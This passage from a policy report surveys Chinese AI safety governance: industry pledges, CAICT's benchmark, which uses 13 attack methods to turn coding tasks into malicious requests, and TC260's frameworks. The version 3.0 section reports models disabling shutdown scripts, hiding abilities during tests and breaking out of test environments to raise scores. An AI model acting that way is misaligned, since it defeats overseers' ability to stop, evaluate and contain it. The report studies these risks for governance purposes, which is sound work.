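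CAICT's report names companies elsewhere and gives more concrete examples. China Mobile has issued internal guidelines on AI security risks. Tencent has built a tool that checks 30 kinds of AI software components for known weaknesses, and iFlytek audits its training platform and other services for flaws that would let an intruder in. This work is useful and fits the pledges on risk management and infrastructure, but most of it is ordinary cybersecurity that these companies would need even without the pledges.

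No one appears to be checking the disclosures yet. In July 2025 CAICT promised to follow up through disclosure and "test verification" (测试验证). Six months later its report still described verification as a future step, and suggested using controlled trials and cooperation with third parties to make sure that disclosures are true. It cited a pilot in Singapore that tested AI systems from companies in several countries within a common framework and was followed by a public report. If CAICT checks the disclosures itself, it will be assessing members of its own alliance.

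There is also no sign of a second round of disclosures in 2026. That July, 31 companies, including Tencent, Baidu and Meituan, did sign a separate, narrower pledge to protect personal information in AI agents, as Sina's *《智能体个人信息保护自律公约》发布 31家企业共促AI生态规范* (2026) reported. They announced it at the China Internet Conference.

### Did DeepSeek drop out?

In October 2025, AI Frontiers wrote that DeepSeek was "conspicuously absent from the second round of commitments". That absence would matter because DeepSeek had become the best-known Chinese AI developer since signing the first text. A reply to the article disputed the claim. It described the July 2025 text as AIIA's plan for future work, which no company had yet had a chance to sign, and said DeepSeek was among the companies that had just disclosed how they were keeping the original pledges.

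CAICT's documents support the reply more, although "work plan" is a poor description. The 2025 Commitments Framework is a full set of pledges in the same form as the first, and its text describes it as a code of conduct. But CAICT announced it without a list of signatories, and neither the announcement nor the 2026 report mentions a new round of signing. DeepSeek also probably never left, because the 17 original companies and the five additions make 22, which is CAICT's total for January 2026. If DeepSeek had withdrawn, the total would have been 21 unless another company had replaced it.

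Whether DeepSeek disclosed its practices is less certain, because CAICT's report does not name the 18 companies that did. DeepSeek has reportedly tested its models for frontier risks, including self-replication and the ability to carry out cyberattacks, but it has not published the results. This is a better reason to criticize DeepSeek than the missing signature, because the company promised in 2024 to share its frontier safety research with the public.

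### What the AI Safety Benchmark tests

AIIA can also test models directly with its AI Safety Benchmark. For models that write code, for example, CAICT's testers build risky tasks around fragments of real open-source software, then use 13 attack methods to turn these tasks into malicious requests. This produces more than 15,000 test items in nine programming languages. Other parts of the benchmark cover models that describe or generate images. Version 2.0, from 2025, has five areas: content, protection, applications, usage scenarios and frontier risks.

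In November 2025, CAICT reported on 15 code models from Zhipu, DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen family, and rated two as high risk. One concern was how often people without expertise could get a model to produce complete attack code. Such misuse is close to what the revised pledge on frontier risks describes.

Even so, the benchmark does not test whether companies keep their pledges. A good score is some evidence that a model is safe, but it cannot show whether the company had its own experts attack the model before release, as the pledge on testing requires, or whether it encrypts its data or has put anyone in charge of safety. CAICT's report presents the benchmark and the pledges as separate measures, and using tests to verify what signatories disclose is still a proposal.

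### How Chinese signatories of the Seoul commitments have done

Zhipu, now called Z.ai, was the only Chinese company to sign at Seoul. By September 2025, the number of signatories had grown from 16 to 20. AI Frontiers wrote in October that none of the Chinese signatories had fulfilled the commitments and that compliance was patchy worldwide.

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, at first gave conflicting accounts of whether Z.ai had published a safety framework. Its *Indicator Frontier AI Safety Commitments AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2025) listed the framework as published, with implementation in progress, but in another assessment from the same month, the institute could find no public framework. Z.ai did say that it had a written policy of promptly telling a regulator if tests showed that a model exceeded the company's "unacceptable-risk" threshold.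 Z.ai may therefore have the kind of limit that the Seoul commitments call for, but outsiders cannot see where it is set.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which covers evidence up to 3 June 2026, found that Z.ai still had no published framework two years after Seoul. Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek had none either, but they had not signed at Seoul and so had not promised one. A panel of seven experts, including Zeng Yi of Beijing-AISI, gave Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud a D- overall and DeepSeek an F. The index found Z.ai more open than the other two, but called its reliance on government guidance "complete passivity" in the face of existential risk.

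All three companies have signed AIIA's pledges, so the index is also a rough outside check on their promise of transparency. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud each received a D for sharing information, and DeepSeek received a D-. These grades call for some caution because they also reflect matters that AIIA's pledges do not cover, such as a company's stance on regulation, and because only Z.ai answered the institute's questionnaire.

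Western companies have also retreated from their commitments. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approach red lines, in some cases because competitors might not pause too. The Chinese texts never contained such a pledge, so on this point the two sides are closer in practice than their documents suggest. But the four Western companies still publish safety frameworks that outsiders can criticize.

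## How do the government's initiative and TC260's framework relate to these bodies?

TC260 wrote its safety framework to implement the Chinese government's Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, and CnAISDA's founders also presented their association as a way to implement it. The Initiative created no institution and set no rules for companies, so its effect depends on how other bodies have acted on it.

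### From the Initiative to WAICO

The Initiative has eleven points, most of them addressed to governments. The English text that UNCTAD reprints says countries should "put equal emphasis on development and security" and build a system for testing AI according to its level of risk. It also says developers should make their systems more explainable and predictable, and "ensure that AI always remains under human control". The last point supports talks within the United Nations on an international institution to govern AI.

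The Initiative also addresses China's place in the world economy. In it, the government opposes "exclusive groups" that obstruct other countries' AI development and "unilateral coercive measures" that disrupt the supply chain. Beijing often uses the second phrase for American export controls. A Chinese body can therefore claim to implement the Initiative by working on safety, access to technology or both.

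The government turned these principles into a longer program on 26 July 2025, at the same Shanghai conference where CnAISDA held its first big session. The *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025), published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, has 13 points, and only the tenth is mainly about safety. It calls for risk assessment, stricter treatment of riskier systems, shared information about threats and a joint emergency response. The eleventh makes the UN the "main channel" and backs its scientific panel and global dialogue on AI. Another point proposes platforms for countries to recognize each other's safety assessments. The plan refers to controllability in general terms but does not repeat the demand for permanent human control. It mentions neither CnAISDA nor AIIA.

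A year later, again during WAIC, governments founded the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) with 29 member states. It is based in Shanghai, according to *网信产业动态周报* (July 2026), a weekly digest from a state engineering center. In the same week, NDRC and other ministries issued a plan with eight lines of action for international AI cooperation. One is joint work on safety governance, and most of the others deal with development, such as data, computing power, open-source software and training.

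### One risk in the TC260 Framework

TC260 published its *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0* on 9 September 2024. The framework opens with principles and then separates flaws in the technology itself, such as unreliable output or poisoned data, from dangers in its use. It lists technical measures for each group of risks, then measures for government and industry. The last part has separate advice for developers, service providers, users in sensitive fields such as government, and the general public.

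The risk of AI-assisted weapons of mass destruction shows how these parts connect. TC260 lists it among the real-world risks of using AI, because a model could greatly reduce the skill a non-expert needs to design, make or obtain nuclear, biological or chemical weapons. On the technical side, TC260 recommends that developers keep sensitive data from these fields out of the training material. It also recommends that providers restrict a system to its intended purpose and be able to trace what customers end up using it for.

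The measures for government add tests by level of risk and a register of systems whose computing and reasoning capacities pass a threshold, for which TC260 gives no figure. The framework advises developers to test their systems regularly and write detailed reports, and it advises providers to report incidents to the authorities, but none of this advice mentions the weapons risk. A developer could therefore follow its own part of the framework closely without ever checking what information its model can give about pathogens.

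The countermeasures for loss of control are even weaker. TC260 lists it last among the ethical risks, as something that may happen "in the future", and describes AI that copies itself, acquires resources and tries to seize control from people. The matching technical measures are filters against discrimination and emergency controls for AI in key sectors. TC260 also says users in those sectors should keep AI under human control and be able to return quickly to older methods after an accident.

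The first version also calls on industry associations to write self-regulation conventions that "exceed regulatory requirements". The Shanghai Declaration, which the 2024 WAIC issued two months earlier, had similarly encouraged "more timely and agile self-discipline norms for the industry". AIIA released its pledges in December 2024, so they fit an official request, though much of their wording probably came from the Seoul commitments.

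### Versions 2.0 and 3.0

TC260 and CNCERT-CC, China's computer emergency response center, released version 2.0 of the framework on 15 September 2025. It adds a third group of risks, for wider effects on society such as falling demand for labor. The text of the first version has only two groups, although Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* attributes all three to it. Law scholar Wen Yuheng also dates the third group to version 2.0 in a China Central Television interview, excerpted in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026).

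The second version also gives regulators a way to grade risks. SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* lists five levels, from low to extremely serious. A system's level depends on its setting, intelligence and scale of use. The advice is now organized by stage of a system's life, from research to everyday use, instead of by type of user.

In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, Sheehan and Singer (2025) call the new version of TC260's framework the first authoritative Chinese discussion of the risks of open-weight models. TC260 warns that such models make it easier for criminals to train malicious ones, and that a flaw in a base model can spread to everything people build on it. TC260 proposes only to strengthen the assessment of such flaws, which Sheehan and Singer find unsatisfying. CnAISDA's proposals had a similar gap.

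TC260 now accepts that broad training data may contain basic knowledge of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. It adds that terrorists might obtain this knowledge through retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model looks up documents while it answers. One of its remedies is still to keep sensitive material out of the training data, which does little about documents the model looks up later.

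The treatment of loss of control changed more. Version 2.0 adds a principle on it and an appendix under which people should keep the final decision at critical stages. For extreme situations, it suggests "circuit breakers" and "one-click control". According to China Daily (2025), cybersecurity professor Hong Yanqing wrote that the principle must guard against runaway risks to human survival.

A third version appeared on 14 September 2026. According to 新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), TC260 organized the drafting under CAC's guidance, with a CAC data center, research institutes and companies. The preface to TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) warns that AI already shows signs of improving itself at an accelerating rate, and raises the question of whether its speed and direction could escape human foresight and control. The principles call for research toward an international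 consensus on catastrophic risks. They also call for laws, monitoring, early warning and emergency response to keep AI under human control.

TC260 now lists some behavior as a flaw of current models that version 1.0 had described as a future possibility. It cites reports of models that disabled shutdown scripts and kept working, and models that hid their abilities once they noticed a test. Some models broke out of a test environment and into real outside systems to improve their scores. TC260 concludes that such behavior casts doubt on whether people can interrupt these systems and whether safety tests still work.

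Version 3.0 also has an appendix on managing the risks of AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own. It covers robots and self-directed cyberattacks in more detail. It criticizes closed model releases because outsiders can hardly audit their safeguards, and open releases because users can remove the safeguards and developers can't repair every copy.

### The CAC line and the MIIT line

Two groups of bodies work on AI safety standards, one linked to CAC and the other to MIIT. The CAC group consists of TC260 and the AI committee of the Cyber Security Association of China, an industry body. TC260 formally belongs to the national standards administration, but Sheehan and Singer place it under CAC, which has guided the framework. The MIIT group consists of AIIA, CAICT and the ministry's own standards committee, MIIT/TC1.

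The CAC line has quickly turned guidance into standards. In January 2025, four months after the first framework, TC260 published a draft map of the standards needed to carry it out. Some of these, on labeling AI-generated content, were in force by that October. Ten days after releasing version 2.0, TC260 invited organizations to help write a formal standard on grading risks. Sheehan and Singer take this as evidence that the framework is mainly for a domestic audience, despite its official English translation. They also note that TC260 released version 2.0 at a Chinese cybersecurity event rather than at the UN General Assembly a week later.

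In the preface to its January 2026 report on safety governance, CAICT, which is under MIIT, presents its proposals as a continuation of its own publications since 2021, including a 2022 AI safety framework. CAICT is also leading a risk-management standard that is close in subject to TC260's work on grading.

The two lines share many participants. In January 2026 TC260 circulated a draft guide to the safe use of AI, *人工智能应用安全指引 总则* (2026). Its list of drafters begins with the China Electronics Standardization Institute, which belongs to MIIT. Another MIIT institute, the Fifth Electronics Research Institute, appears right after CAC's data center and CNCERT-CC. Huawei, Alibaba's cloud business, Ant and Volcano Engine also took part, and companies from the same corporate groups signed AIIA's pledges. CAICT is not on the list, but the list is incomplete, so its absence is weak evidence about its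 relations with TC260.

The shared drafting between the two sides is documented, but a rivalry is only an inference from the fact that both write standards on similar subjects and gain influence when companies adopt them. Geopolitechs comes closest to this view, arguing that CAC uses TC260's yearly updates to keep its influence while it holds back on new binding rules. However, Geopolitechs is interpreting CAC's motives, and it doesn't mention any dispute with MIIT.

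### Severe risks in six documents

| Document | Loss of control | Help with weapons of mass destruction |
|---|---|---|
| Global AI Governance Initiative, October 2023 | AI must always remain under human control | Not mentioned; opposes misuse by terrorists |
| TC260 Framework 1.0, September 2024 | A future risk that AI copies itself and seizes control; few specific measures | Named as a risk; filter training data, trace final use |
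| AIIA's 2024 Commitments, December 2024 | Assess "uncontrollable elements" in agents and robots | No specific pledge |
| CnAISDA's founding proposals, February 2025 | Red lines and early warning for systems that may pose existential risks | Cooperate against misuse by terrorists and extremists |
| 2025 Commitments Framework, July 2025 | "Uncontrollable elements" dropped | Prevent misuse in high-risk settings, which it leaves undefined |
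| TC260 Framework 2.0, September 2025 | People keep the final decision; circuit breakers for extreme cases | Warns of weapons knowledge in training data and retrieval |

CnAISDA took its list of likely wrongdoers almost directly from the Initiative, which names terrorists, "extreme forces" and transnational criminal groups. It went further than the Initiative in its reference to existential risk. TC260's framework is the most specific about weapons, perhaps because it has to pair each risk with a countermeasure that an engineer could apply.

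The documents that companies signed are the vaguest on both subjects. In July 2025, CAICT dropped "uncontrollable elements" from the pledges, and less than two months later TC260 gave loss of control a principle of its own. Because these changes went in opposite directions, the two sides probably did not coordinate their texts closely. The difference may also arise because companies are expected to keep the promises they sign, while TC260 only offers advice.

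### Has WAICO replaced CnAISDA?

Geopolitechs predicted in September 2025 that the planned organization, which it called WAIO, would replace CnAISDA as China's main vehicle for AI safety governance. It also expected CAC to keep its regulatory system domestic and leave international representation to the new body.

Official texts from 2026 partly support this. In version 3.0's principle on international cooperation, TC260 names WAICO as a platform for aligning countries' strategies, rules and technical standards. The principle does not mention CnAISDA. WAICO also resembles an idea from the first version, in which TC260 proposed studying an "AI safety governance alliance" to give developing countries a stronger voice.

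The foreign ministry did not mention CnAISDA either when asked about AI risks. Warnings from Anthropic researchers that AI could escape control and cause human extinction had drawn attention in China, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). On 15 September a journalist asked the ministry how it assessed the danger that AI could help make biological weapons. Its spokesman, Guo Jiakun, pointed to the framework released the day before and to the UN as the main channel, according to TMTPost's *如何评估人工智能可能被用于制造生物武器等风险？外交部回应* (2026). He did not mention WAICO.

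But CnAISDA was still active in July 2026, the month WAICO was founded, when it held its closed-door dialogue with foreign delegates. WAICO's members are states, whereas CnAISDA consists of Chinese research institutions. An organization of 29 governments can negotiate common rules, but it cannot serve as China's counterpart to the British institute, as Geopolitechs expected. If WAICO ever sets up the mutual recognition of safety tests that the 2025 Action Plan proposed, it will need laboratories to run the tests, and several of CnAISDA's members already do such work.

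The prediction was about half right by the end of 2026. WAICO ranks higher politically and has a place in official plans, while CnAISDA remains a channel for specialists. WAICO is only a few months old, and its founding agreement is weak evidence of how much attention it will give to severe risks.

### What binds developers now

None of the three versions of the TC260 Framework is binding. Wen told China Central Television that regulators may use version 3.0 as a benchmark when they supervise AI products. Companies therefore have some reason to follow it, even though no one can fine them for ignoring the framework itself.

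The binding rules cover narrower subjects. CAC's earlier rules and the labeling requirements for AI-generated content are in force. Interim measures on human-like AI services, such as AI companions, took effect in July 2026. Sheehan and Singer did not expect the growing attention to weapons and loss of control to displace political content as the main concern of China's binding rules.

Agents may be the first area where mandatory rules address some of TC260's newer concerns. In late July 2026 the national standards administration ordered work on a mandatory standard for the security of AI agents, according to *网信产业动态周报* (July 2026). Companies would have to comply with the standard once it takes effect, but they do not have to follow the appendix on agents in version 3.0. How far the standard will deal with loss of control depends on the final text.

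Testing is another weak point. Wang Zhiwei, an official at CAC's data center, said in September 2026 that China still lacked regular professional tests for poisoned training data, backdoors in open-source components and the strength of models' safeguards (央广网, *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面*, 2026). In the same report, Li Yangchun of a cyberspace research institute described a system that combines companies' own assessments, third-party checks and spot checks by regulators. AIIA's pledges so far include only companies' own assessments.

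A general AI law could change more than any single standard. NDRC spokesman Jiang Yi said on 31 July 2026 that the agency would speed up work on such a law, and that it should take account of domestic and international concerns and of present and long-term needs. Lawmakers could draw on TC260's framework, which already arranges its advice by life-cycle stage and grades risks in five levels. For example, they could require tests for dangerous abilities before release, or give a regulator the power to stop a model in the highest risk grade.

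The law could also settle whether CAC, MIIT or another agency supervises frontier models, which would affect how much AIIA's pledges matter. In July, Jiang gave no date for the law and did not say which duties it would contain. He promised a "dynamic balance" between development and safety, similar to what the Initiative called for in 2023.
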